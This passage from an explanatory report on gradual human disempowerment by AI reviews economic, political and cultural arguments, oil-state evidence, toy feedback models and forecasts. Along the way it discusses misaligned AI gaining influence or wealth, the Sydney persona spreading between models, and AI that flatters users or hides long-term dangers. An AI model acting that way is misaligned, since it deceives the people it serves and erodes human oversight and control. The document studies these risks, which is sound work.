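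The optimistic case is that AI would create so much wealth that generosity would be cheap. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* describes a scenario in which growth is so great that the rich could afford to give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. Trammell argues that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer have to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. A passage quoted in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes the result as a "much richer Norway", with AI in place of oil. Norway invests its oil profits in a national fund, which plausibly benefits most of its citizens.

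Most people start with far less than 54% of the AI. Trammell reports that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% had no stocks in 2022. The poorer half of the country holds about half of its wealth in property, usually their own homes, which doesn't help produce AI. Private companies' share of US corporate capital has also grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and ordinary savers can rarely invest in them. Without a large transfer of ownership, then, most people would have little share in the boom. Governments could tax capital to fund such a transfer, but investors can move capital abroad far more easily than workers can move.

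Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that even owning everything at the start wouldn't be enough for people to keep their influence. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, but within 100 to 200 years they had lost most of their importance. The new wealth came from factories and railways, which they didn't understand well. They couldn't have bought a share of every business, because much of the growth came from new firms that needed little outside money, just as savers today have trouble investing in start-ups.

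Small losses also add up. If the original owners' share of all wealth shrinks by 1% in every round of growth, it halves after 69 rounds, and if it shrinks by 20%, it halves after about three. Faster growth means more rounds per century. Beren expects people to live better than they do now throughout this process, and thinks it could last decades or even centuries.

The weak point of the comparison is that the aristocrats lost their wealth to other people. Humanity as a whole would lose out in the same way only if AI systems could build up their own wealth, and the law doesn't currently let them own property. In replies to the essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, one reader adds that people would probably keep most of the capital if AI systems reliably served their owners. That would be like a matching share of the industrialists working to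 enrich the aristocracy. Another points out that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average, but others respond that this counts only the families that survived.

Trammell and Beren make opposite predictions about the richest owners. Trammell treats AI as property that people can pass on, so he expects those who are wealthiest at the transition, or their heirs, to end up with almost everything. Beren expects independent AI systems to dilute their holdings. The difference may not matter much to someone with a small pension, since neither forecast leaves her with a noticeable share.

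### Receiving income and deciding how it is invested

Even people who do well out of AI might have no say in what it does. Suppose a retired accountant has $200,000 in a fund that owns shares in thousands of companies. Her dividends triple, but she doesn't choose whether those companies build homes or data centres, and she would struggle to find out why they chose one over the other. If she sells her shares, another investor will buy them and the companies will carry on as before.

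Investors were in a similar position long before AI. Beren argues that managers know much more about a company than its owners do and care more about it, so owners can usually do little more than prevent the worst abuses. AI managers would widen the gap by working faster and in industries that few people understood. Owners could then lose control well before they lost any money, as the payroll company's manager did when he had only a weekly summary.

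Trammell wants governments to distribute capital itself, rather than only the income from it, because he thinks this would keep "real power" widely shared. It would help, since a million small shareholders acting together can at least replace a board. But they would need to know enough to judge when to do so, and they would need other managers who could take over.

Someone who lives entirely on government payments is in a weaker position than the retired accountant, however generous the payments are. They have no shares to vote with and no work to withhold, so they couldn't put any economic pressure on the government if it cut their payments.

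## How governments and culture could stop depending on people

People who live on government payments have no work to withhold, but their government may still need them in other ways. Governments need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and staff offices and courts. This gives citizens some influence even between elections, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken this influence. They make a similar argument about culture, which they define to include beliefs, habits and values as well as art and media. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, but AI could remove that need.

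### Taxes and the bargains behind them

Governments get money from their citizens, who can make it hard to collect. Kulveit and colleagues point out that tax collection relies on most people paying without constant coercion. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' wages also has a reason to keep them educated and employed.

*Warmaking and Statemaking as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1982) traces the political side of this dependence through European history. Rulers needed armies to defeat their rivals, and money to pay for those armies. British taxes rose from 15% to 24% of national income during the Napoleonic Wars. Rulers got the money by bargaining with the people who had it, which left the rulers vulnerable to courts, assemblies and lenders who could refuse more credit. Tilly thought that oil exporters could skip much of this bargaining because they could pay for their armies by selling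 oil abroad. He compared them to Spain when it was receiving riches from America.

He also warned readers not to rely too heavily on the argument, calling the evidence thin and saying that applying Europe's history to the modern world was like "walking on water". The political scientist Boucoyannis disputes even the European part, finding that representative institutions failed where rulers started out weak and their subjects could bargain hard. If that is right, taxpayers may not have won representation through their bargaining power, and they would not necessarily lose representation if they lost that power.

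How much less would a government need its workers' taxes? Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing work:

$$\frac{\text{maximum labour tax revenue}}{\text{GDP}} = \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

Here *α* is capital's share of income, so 1 − *α* is the labour share, and *ε* describes how strongly taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. In the earlier illustration, the AI boom raised output 21-fold and cut the labour share from 60% to 13%. If *ε* is 0.5, the maximum falls from 46% of GDP to 12%. The government could therefore collect over five times as much from workers as before, but it would need them much less because the owners of AI would have far more income to tax.

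### Evidence from oil states

A rentier state gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens' work. In theory, an autocrat with oil money is harder to replace with a democracy because he can keep taxes low, buy off critics and pay for more police. Scholars have summed up this theory as "no representation without taxation", according to *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner's review of five decades of research.

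*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) found that countries didn't become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on natural resources, and many versions of the analysis suggested that resources helped democracy. Earlier studies had mostly compared countries with one another over fairly short periods, so some lasting feature of a country might explain both its reliance on oil and its lack of democracy. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, with data going back to 1800.

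Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and concluded that both sides were partly right. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person a year before 1918, so more than half of the period provided no evidence about oil's effects. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept most of the profits from the developing world's oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, or five times the rate if only countries with at least $500 of oil per person count as producers.

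Andersen and Ross also object to how Haber and Menaldo interpret the histories of 53 resource-reliant countries, most of which became somewhat more democratic. Countries without oil moved further toward democracy, so the oil producers' progress doesn't show that oil was harmless.

The timing is good evidence for the theory, since oil should protect a government only when the government gets the money. But the effect varies a great deal by region. Smith and Waldner report that since the early 1980s Latin America's oil producers have become democratic, while those in the Middle East have stayed autocratic. They think any curse is mostly limited to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Even there, they suspect survivorship bias, which arises when a sample contains only the cases that lasted, and they find no curse once they correct for it. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*,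 is more confident and reports robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer.

The comparison with AI is even looser. AI companies might keep most of the profits, as foreign oil companies once did. Irwin and colleagues note that multinational technology companies already avoid tax by moving profits to low-tax countries. A government that lost its income tax revenue and couldn't tax AI would be short of money, which is a different problem from no longer needing its citizens. The oil studies are also mostly about whether autocracies become democratic, so they are weak evidence about whether an established democracy would decay.

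Norway is the hopeful case among oil-rich countries. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays that applies the oil comparison to AI, puts Norway's oil fund at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with an honest civil service, working courts and an active press. *The Intelligence Curse* also cites a study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

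Norway's example is encouraging for today's rich democracies, but it is a mild test. Oil provides about 30% of the government's revenue, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia, so the government has always needed its taxpayers. It also needs Norwegians to run the ministries and serve in the army.

Autocracies with similar oil wealth have treated their citizens very differently. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each country had slightly more than $8,000 of resource income per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had a single ruler from then on. By 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births had fallen from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Oman, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela live in abject poverty, which is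 hard to reconcile with Oman's low child mortality.

Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to whether rulers fear revolt. In Oman and most of the other Gulf monarchies, credible threats of revolt pushed rulers to build welfare states. If Eibl and Hertog are right, oil money alone doesn't free a government from depending on its people. It also matters whether the people can still threaten the government, which depends heavily on the government's soldiers and police.

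### Soldiers and police who can refuse

Even a totalitarian government needs people to guard it, and Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this limits rulers. A government can't do too much harm to the part of the population its forces come from, because those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Individual soldiers and whole units can also refuse orders.

Suppose a president who has lost an election orders the police to clear protesters from a square, and the job takes 2,000 officers. If half of them call in sick, the order fails. Now suppose 20 technicians could do the same job with armed drones. The president needs only 20 willing people, and he can choose them for their loyalty. The protesters have lost most of the protection they had when officers could refuse, even though people still control every machine.

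Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to make surveillance wider and more accurate, so a government could predict unrest and break it up before it put pressure on anyone. They think rivalry between countries will push even reluctant governments to automate, since an army that relies on people may be slower than one that doesn't.

Tilly saw a version of this problem in countries that received their weapons and military training from abroad. European rulers had built their armies through long struggles with their subjects, and had made concessions along the way. Rulers supplied by a foreign patron made fewer concessions, and their armies came to overshadow every other organisation in the country. A government that bought an automated police force from a contractor would similarly avoid making concessions.

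Human forces aren't always a safeguard. Soldiers have staged coups and carried out massacres, and a machine that reliably refused unlawful orders might protect civilians better than a frightened conscript. But that protection would depend on who wrote the machine's rules and who could change them. A president might be able to rewrite those rules overnight, which isn't possible with a conscript's conscience.

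### Officials and judges

Governments also need people to apply their rules. Suppose a minister orders a benefits office to stop payments to anyone who misses an appointment. Some caseworkers call claimants first and learn that one was in hospital. Others complain to their managers, and one talks to a newspaper. The minister may well have to soften the rule. Software could carry out the original order in every case by the next morning, and the minister might never learn that a claimant had been in hospital.

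Caseworkers' discretion harms some claimants. An official who phones the claimants she likes and stops the others' benefits is being unfair, and software might be more consistent. Kulveit and colleagues accept that government by AI could reduce petty corruption and improve public services. They also point out that it would appeal to rulers because AI officials wouldn't take bribes, build up power of their own or object on principle.

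Courts are supposed to catch agencies' bad decisions. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that government agencies increasingly use AI to produce, interpret and carry out policy, while the law on delegating power, giving reasons and judicial review still assumes a human official. Their argument is largely conceptual, and they don't measure how much agencies have handed over to AI. If a claimant challenges a caseworker's decision in court, the judge can ask the caseworker what she considered. An AI system can also produce a reason, but it may not be what drove the decision, and the judge might need another AI system to find out.

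AI could also help to write laws. Kulveit and colleagues worry that legislation might become too complex for anyone to understand without AI. Most people already need a lawyer to follow the law, and a cheap AI lawyer would help anyone who can't afford a human one. But a lawyer's client can usually get a second opinion from someone who reasons independently. If AI systems drafted the law, applied it and advised everyone on it, a mistake they all shared might go unnoticed.

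### Would the vote be enough?

Drago and Laine use "the intelligence curse" for what they think happens when powerful organisations no longer need people's work. In their view, governments and companies look after people because people bring in money and affect who stays in power. AI that could do most jobs would remove the first reason. In their example, parents might still want human teachers, but a government would get little back from paying for them, because the pupils would never earn taxable wages.

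They expect the effect to be stronger than the curse of oil. Oil runs out, so an oil state has some reason to educate its people for afterwards, and it needs workers to run the wells until then. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If taxes on AI companies pushed that figure towards the share that Saudi Arabia gets from oil, they would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

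One objection is that citizens would still have their votes. Retired people do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet politicians in most democracies court them, because there are many of them and they turn out to vote. Governments could also afford to be generous, though *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that the greater danger is that today's inequalities of power become fixed.

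Drago and Laine partly agree, since they think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse. But it is unclear whether elections would still constrain a government that needed people for nothing else. Somebody has to count the ballots, rule on disputes and make the loser leave. Today a president who wants to ignore a result needs thousands of officials, judges and soldiers to go along with him. This protects retired people as much as anyone, even though they no longer do those jobs.

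The reply is therefore convincing for a country where machines do most of the paid work but people still run the elections, courts and security forces. It is much weaker for a country that has automated those too. No country has yet been in either position, and evidence from the oil states can't settle whether the reply holds, because those states all employ human police.

Elections could also continue as usual but decide less. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. Voters might keep their payments but have little say over anything else. AI may also come to influence voters' opinions.

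### Ideas that need people to carry them

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a kind of evolution. Recipes, religions, slogans and customs compete for attention, and those that people copy most survive. Some spread because they are useful, as money and good farming methods did. Others spread like parasites, by exploiting people's weaknesses. Both kinds have needed human hosts. An idea that did its hosts too much harm died out, because they died, gave it up or lost out to healthier communities.

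A little arithmetic shows how AI could weaken this limit. Suppose a movement persuades its 100,000 followers to refuse all medical treatment. Each year it gains 10 recruits for every 100 followers, and loses 20 who die or leave. It shrinks by 10% a year, and after ten years fewer than 35,000 followers remain. Now suppose AI-run accounts bring in another 10,000 recruits a year, however many followers there are. If *b* is the yearly rate of recruitment by followers, *d* the rate of loss and *a* the number recruited by AI, the movement settles at

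$$N = \frac{a}{d-b} = \frac{10{,}000}{0.20-0.10} = 100{,}000$$

The movement no longer dies out, even though it is as deadly as before. The numbers are invented and based on the assumption that AI never runs out of people to persuade.

In the more extreme version of the argument, AI systems would make, choose and pass on ideas among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues describe an early hint of this. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on a moody and occasionally hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies, including Llama 3.1 405B, could then take on a similar character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and people did most of the spreading because they found it entertaining. AI companies now usually adjust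 their models to stop it from appearing, so people can so far still suppress such a character when they notice it and want to.

AI could also make harmful content develop faster. Even if people kept choosing what to read and watch, AI could try out far more versions of a conspiracy theory or an addictive video than human writers can. Societies took years to grow wary of spam and online radicalisation, and they might have much less time to adjust to harmful content made with AI.

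Culture's dependence on people has never strongly limited the harm it can do to them. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that ideologies have driven people to murder and genocide, and a movement can do enormous damage before it collapses. People could also lose influence over culture without culture appearing to decline. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. Human art could likewise flourish while AI systems produced and chose most of what people saw.

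### How much AI content there is, and how much it matters

In the arithmetic above, *a* counts the people AI wins over, not the amount of material it produces. AI can produce a great deal of material and win over few people. The music streaming service Deezer has reported receiving tens of thousands of fully AI-generated tracks a day, but they account for only a small share of what its users stream, and Deezer has found that many of those streams are fraudulent rather than real listening.

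The share may be so small partly because Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. The figures therefore don't measure how popular the music would be if Deezer promoted it like any other. They still show that a company that controls distribution can limit the reach of large amounts of AI material, at least when it can recognise the material and wants to.

AI could damage elections without changing anyone's opinions. If a chatbot gives a voter the wrong registration deadline and she doesn't see the right date elsewhere, she can lose her vote.

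AI can also influence writing that people still regard as their own. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects from their own cultures, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions led the Indian participants to write in a more Western style and also affected what they wrote about. The experiment measured short pieces of writing, so it doesn't show that anyone's opinions became more alike, or that the change lasted once the suggestions stopped. A count like Deezer's wouldn't capture this kind of influence, because each piece had a human author.

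## Whether these losses would combine and become permanent

People who lose influence in one part of life can often use another part to win it back. Workers who can't bargain for better pay can vote for a higher minimum wage, and citizens whose government ignores them can strike. A loss becomes much harder to reverse if people's economic and political influence weaken at once. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken both, and that people could then have no way to recover what they had lost.

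### The argument in six steps

| Claim | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|
| Economies, governments and other large systems serve human interests fairly well. | Observation |
| They do so partly because people vote and spend, and partly because the systems need human work and thinking. | Observation, plus a theory about causes |
| Systems that need people less will serve them less. | Prediction |
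| AI may outcompete people for key roles, partly because it can pursue its instructions more ruthlessly. | Prediction, with early evidence in a few jobs |
| When one system stops serving people, others become more likely to follow. | Prediction, with some historical support |
| People could lose their influence permanently, and in the extreme case die out. | Conclusion |

Large systems such as economies and states seem to serve people fairly well, with obvious exceptions such as wars and pollution. Humanity has become more numerous, richer and longer-lived, which would be surprising if these systems worked mostly against people. It is harder to establish why they serve people. Democracy and industrial work spread over roughly the same period in many countries, so it is hard to tell from history how much each contributed.

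The conclusion depends most on two of the predictions: that governments will serve their citizens less once they need their work less, and that trouble in one system will spread to others. The first could be wrong if elections alone can keep a government serving its citizens. If the second is wrong, governments could repair the damage that AI did to wages. Kulveit and colleagues expect trouble to spread because companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion. Rich companies have influenced governments before, but governments have also taxed them heavily and broken them up, so history shows that trouble can spread this way but not that it is likely to.

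The early stages could look like success. A company that adopts AI advice earns more, and its competitors copy it. If its board later overrules the AI, the share price may plunge because the AI had the better strategy. The directors then learn not to overrule it, even if the AI's idea of success gradually moves away from what is good for people.

### Moving the burden onto the state

Suppose a bookkeeper earns $40,000 a year and pays $8,000 in tax. AI takes over her job, and the government replaces her take-home pay with a payment of $32,000. She can buy as much as before. But the government used to need her $8,000, and she could look for another job if her employer treated her badly. Now she depends on the government for all her income, and it gets no tax from her work.

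This is burden shifting, in which fixing a problem in one system makes people depend more on another. The payment solves the bookkeeper's money problem, but it makes her depend on the state just as the state comes to need her less. If citizens then rely on public opinion to keep the payments coming, the burden shifts again, to a culture that AI may also be influencing.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, described where this might lead in an interview with 80,000 Hours. People who live on a basic income could get ahead only by persuading the government to give their group more, so many would become full-time activists. Governments would face constant pressure from whichever group was winning at the time, and might respond by reducing citizens' influence. Duvenaud also points out that people who can work can rebuild after losing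 everything they own, but that without that option a bad law or investment could ruin someone for life.

A government could avoid making this decision every year by giving people capital. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, suggests taxing AI, giving everyone money to invest, and letting them spend only the returns. This would reduce the bookkeeper's dependence on the state but not end it, because the state would still have to enforce her property rights. However, confiscating millions of people's shares would probably cause more outrage than trimming a benefit.

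### How a loss could become irreversible

The following model is an illustration, with invented numbers. Let *x* be people's influence over their society, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Each year it changes by

$$\Delta x = -d + r\,x(1-x)$$

where *d* is the pressure to replace people and *r* is their power to restore their influence. The factor *x* is there because people need some influence to win back more, and the factor 1 − *x* because they can't restore what they haven't lost. If the formula takes *x* below zero, it stays at zero.

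With *r* = 0.4, people can win back at most 0.1 a year, which happens when *x* is 0.5. If *d* is 0.05, *x* settles near 0.85. If *d* rises to 0.12, the pressure always exceeds what people can win back, and *x* reaches zero after 25 years. Whether they can recover depends on when the pressure returns to 0.05.

| Years of high pressure | Influence left | Years needed to get back to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
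| 5 | 0.63 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 8 |
| 22 | 0.17 | 21 |
| 23 | 0.11 | Never |

Once influence falls below about 0.15, people cannot resist even the original pressure. A policy that would have worked in year 22 fails in year 23. Influence falls by 0.07 in the first year but by only about 0.02 a year around year 11, so observers might conclude that it was levelling off. The decline then speeds up again.

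The threshold exists only because the model assumes that people lose the power to recover as they lose influence. If they could always call on something independent of their current influence, such as help from abroad or a constitution that officials still obeyed, restoration would be *r*(1 − *x*). With *d* at 0.12, influence would then settle at 0.7, and it would recover whenever the pressure fell, however long people had waited. Which version society resembles matters more than the exact values of *d* and *r*.

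To find out, researchers would first need to measure how much influence people have. They could record how often laws follow majority opinion when powerful companies disagree, or how long a town takes to get rid of an AI system that most residents oppose. Then they would need to check whether places where people have less influence recover more slowly from similar setbacks.

Slower recovery from small losses might also be a warning sign before a collapse. In the first version of the model, people win back about 28% of a small loss in the first year when *d* is 0.05, but only 13% when *d* is 0.09, just below the level at which *x* collapses. Researchers would need many years of consistent records to detect this slowdown, and other factors, such as a more divided electorate, could also cause it.

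### Would AI advisers warn people in time?

Nobody in the model foresees year 23, but real people might, especially with AI's help. Davidson argues that presidents and heads of AI companies would ask truthful AI advisers how to keep their power, and the advisers would warn them about what was happening. Only a few countries and companies would have to cooperate to stop it, and because they would deal with one another repeatedly, each would have a reason to keep its promises. If AI systems were somewhat misaligned at first, people could set millions of them to work on improving alignment, so the flaws might not last long enough for a slow decline to be completed.

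The online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues includes a related idea called strategy-stealing. If a misaligned AI system found an effective way to gain influence, people with equally capable AI on their side could copy it and keep most of their share. Suppose misaligned AI starts with 1% of all resources and spends everything on long-term influence, while people spend only a tenth of their resources that way. The AI would end up with nearly 10% of the influence, a large but one-time gain that leaves people with the rest. People would lose much more if most of them ignored good advice. One participant suggests that human control might shrink a hundredfold if only 1% listened.

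Duvenaud calls AI advice the biggest reason for hope, but he doubts it will be enough. People can see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as they did before the First World War. Governments and companies may also refuse to let the public have AI advisers that are fully on its side. Most people would accept a ban on AI that helps terrorists, but a government could use similar restrictions to stop AI from helping anyone organise an effective protest, while keeping an unrestricted version for itself.

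Some people won't ask in the first place. A participant in the same discussion proposes a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which AI that serves people's preferences can't supply wisdom they don't want. The participant's example is former Venezuelan president Hugo Chávez, who could have asked the world's best economists about price controls. The study of Claude conversations found a similar pattern on a small scale, with users mostly receiving the kind of answer they had asked for.

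Davidson tried to make the best case against his own view. In it, companies stop selling AI that tells customers about long-term dangers, because such warnings make the companies look bad and customers prefer flattery. He found the story coherent but unlikely, because AI has to be accurate about things people can check, and this honesty might carry over to things they can't. Current assistants offer only limited reassurance. In the Claude study, the potential for distortion was much lower in conversations about software, where users can run the code, than about relationships, though relationships also offer more opportunities for distortion.

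Another proposed solution is corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that a strong form of it would solve this problem. Strong corrigibility would remove one obstacle, but somebody would still have to want the correction and have the authority to order it.

### Votes and property may protect only a few people

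Davidson's other main objection is that people would still own the machines. Wages might disappear, but the income would go to owners of capital, all of them human. If AI systems did earn their own money, governments could tax it at more than 50%. He also sees no reason for competition to force owners to give AI its own property, because an owner could let AI run a company unsupervised and still collect the profits.

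On this view, gradual disempowerment would usually end with a small group of people in control. Davidson guesses that a future in which every human loses power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He finds it hard to see how the heads of the leading states and AI companies would be unable to protect themselves.

Duvenaud replies that formal ownership is more fragile than it looks. English kings once held great power and are now figureheads. Humans who owned a vast machine economy but didn't understand it or contribute to it could similarly become what he calls "meddlesome parasites". More capable and charismatic AI systems might also win legal rights and then build up their own wealth. But the royal comparison has an obvious weakness, because English kings lost much of their power by force. Parliament's supporters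 executed Charles I after a civil war, and James II lost his throne in a revolution.

Duvenaud expects the greatest danger to come late. For a long time people might live in luxury while the machine economy grew around them. Once that economy had doubled enough times, something basic such as land or energy would become scarce. An acre that supports one family might then power millions of digital minds, and keeping it for the family could come to seem "criminally decadent". A property tax could drive the family out without anyone seizing their home, much as property taxes now push some older people into smaller houses.

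Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objects that the machines could leave the Earth to people, since space contains vastly more resources. Duvenaud answers that somebody would need the authority to make such a promise and enforce it. In his analogy, a city government could protect a forest for the monkeys that live there, but without a government, each new neighbour would have a reason to take another piece of the forest. He admits he has no conclusive story in which people fail to keep even a small income forever.

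Davidson's objection therefore works better against the claim that everyone would lose power than against the claim that most people would. If a hundred people controlled everything, they might be safe, but everyone else would have lost influence. That loss might be less permanent, though, since a small ruling group could split, or its heirs could choose to share power again.

### Does slow adoption give people time?

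In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, however fast the technology improves. Companies have to reorganise their work, and safety rules slow the use of AI where mistakes are dangerous. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned them around it, which also took decades. If AI spreads that slowly, schools, courts and parliaments would have time to adapt.

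Davidson argues that much of the work on this problem can wait because the problem would develop slowly. People will understand it much better once it has begun, and will have better AI to help them. A sudden takeover is more urgent because nobody may be able to respond after it starts.

The evidence on speed is mixed. Few US employees strongly agree that AI has transformed their workplace, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account. Inside OpenAI, however, agents were completing far more research tasks without human help by October 2026 than in March. A few organisations could gain a great deal of power long before the average company changes much.

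In the first version of the model, weaker pressure gives people more time to act. If *d* rises only to 0.105, they have more than 50 years before the point of no return, compared with 22 at 0.12. They still lose everything if they don't act before then, and the longer they wait, the slower the recovery.

Duvenaud says that people have a lot of influence now but are poor at coordinating, and that AI may improve coordination while their influence shrinks. The outcome depends on whether they learn to coordinate while they still have enough influence to act together effectively. He also expects that a slow decline would probably end in something faster, such as a coup in a country that had automated much of its army. If so, a forecast based only on the speed of adoption would overestimate how much time remained.

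### People may resist

*Why do we need social singularity?*, an August 2026 critique by the philosopher Petr Jedlička, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the losses worse but omit feedback that would slow them, including most of what people do when a technology threatens them. In the early nineteenth century, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines, and farm workers later did the same in the Swing Riots. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to demand rules on AI. AI now threatens many highly skilled workers, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were.

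Jedlička also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and China's government tightly controls its companies. A country that adopted AI more cautiously might preserve human influence and show others how to do it. Another source of resistance is psychological, since people who feel that something is taking away their freedom often try to win it back.

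The expectation of powerful AI could be enough to change how AI develops. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in society caused by the anticipated arrival of a technological singularity. People who believed that AI was about to take all the jobs might elect a government that banned it, which would keep the prediction from coming true. A warning about gradual disempowerment could likewise prevent the outcome it describes.

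This is a strong objection to treating the decline as smooth or inevitable. In the model, *r* might rise as people became angrier, and a large enough rise would stop the collapse. But resistance can fail, and Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived and that a failed uprising can strengthen those in power. AI could weaken strikes and revolts by replacing workers and soldiers, which might leave the people with the most reason to be angry with little power to act.

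The timing of resistance may therefore matter more than how angry people are. The American screenwriters went on strike while studios still needed them. Jedlička doesn't estimate how likely successful resistance is, and allows that events could unfold as the gradual accounts describe for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them.

### Collapse instead of drift

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis also begins with many small harms, but it ends in irreversible collapse. According to Jedlička, Kasirzadeh contrasts it with "decisive" risks, in which one abrupt event causes the catastrophe. Manipulation by AI assistants, security failures, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations would each do limited damage, but together they would weaken society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, until a chain of failures caused the collapse.

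Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario almost opposite to Kasirzadeh's, at least at first, in which the economy and the state keep working well but no longer serve people. More frequent breakdowns and slower repairs would be signs of Kasirzadeh's scenario, but Kulveit's might not produce them until very late.

Kasirzadeh's idea also fits the feedback model, as a fall in *r* with no change in *d*. A society could become much more fragile this way without anyone trying harder to replace people. At *d* = 0.05, people can recover from a sudden loss of up to 0.7 when *r* is 0.4. If *r* falls to 0.25, influence settles at 0.72, and a sudden loss of 0.45 makes recovery impossible. If *r* falls below 0.2, influence drops to zero even without a sudden loss.

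The two processes could also happen together. A payroll company that no longer understood its own software would need people less and be less able to cope when the software failed. Jedlička's criticism applies to both accounts, because societies often prepare better after small disasters. A serious AI failure might increase resilience if people survived it and learned the right lesson.

### How likely is it?

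According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Duvenaud puts the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, where "doom" means the destruction of much of what humanity values. That could happen while many people were still alive. The figure doesn't separate the risk from gradual disempowerment from other risks.

Andrew Critch's estimates cover only human extinction. He gives a 35% chance that people will lose control of one of the first AGI systems in a way that kills everyone, and a further 50% chance that people will gradually hand control of the Earth to AGI and then die out through pollution, exhausted resources, war or a combination of these, for a total of 85%. He places 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the following decade.

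A participant in the discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues estimates a roughly 40% chance of a broader set of outcomes that includes extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy. Davidson would probably count many of those cases as rule by a few people rather than the disempowerment of humanity. 80,000 Hours gives no number and says it feels very uncertain. Mowshowitz gives no estimate in his essay's opening either, but he considers disempowerment a major danger even if no sudden takeover happens, and he knows of no good solution.

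These are personal judgments, and no one calculated them from measured values of anything like *d* and *r*. Duvenaud and Critch have spent years studying how AI could go wrong, which gives them relevant knowledge, but people who find the danger convincing are more likely to choose that work. Critch's forecast is the easiest to test. If people still clearly run their economies and governments in 2040, most of the period in which he expects the slower route to begin will have passed without it.

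## Designing AI systems that keep users able to judge

Researchers can test whether changing an AI system's interface makes people check answers they would otherwise have accepted. Most of the designs they have tried make the product slower or more awkward to use, at least some of the time, which annoys users and can lead them to reject good advice.

### Asking for the user's answer first

If a radiologist has to record her own reading before the software shows its answer, she can't simply copy it. When the two differ, she has a reason to look at the scan again. Researchers call such interruptions cognitive forcing functions. They began in medicine and aviation as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). A milder version lets the user decide whether and when to see the AI's answer.

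*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbot design, reports that in earlier trials of one-off decisions, interrupting users reduced automation bias more reliably than giving them explanations did. But in a study of 373 people who judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, none of the three interruptions tested reduced the AI's influence. The failure was clearest among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may also be the most likely to accept an answer unchecked.

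In the trial by Chanda and colleagues, dermatology physicians answered alone before seeing the advice, but they still switched from a right answer to a wrong one 35% of the time. Nobody in the trial saw the advice first, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse that way.

Committing to an answer can also make people defend it against good advice, as the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* seemed to do. In the dermatology trial, the assistant was right and the physician wrong in 171 cases, and the reverse was true in 48. If a stricter design halved the share of right answers that physicians gave up, from 35% to 17.5%, it would save about eight answers. But if it also made them reject the assistant's right answers 41% of the time instead of 36%, they would lose about nine, and the design would do slightly more harm than good. With a more accurate assistant, even a smaller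 rise in wrongly rejected advice would cancel the benefit.

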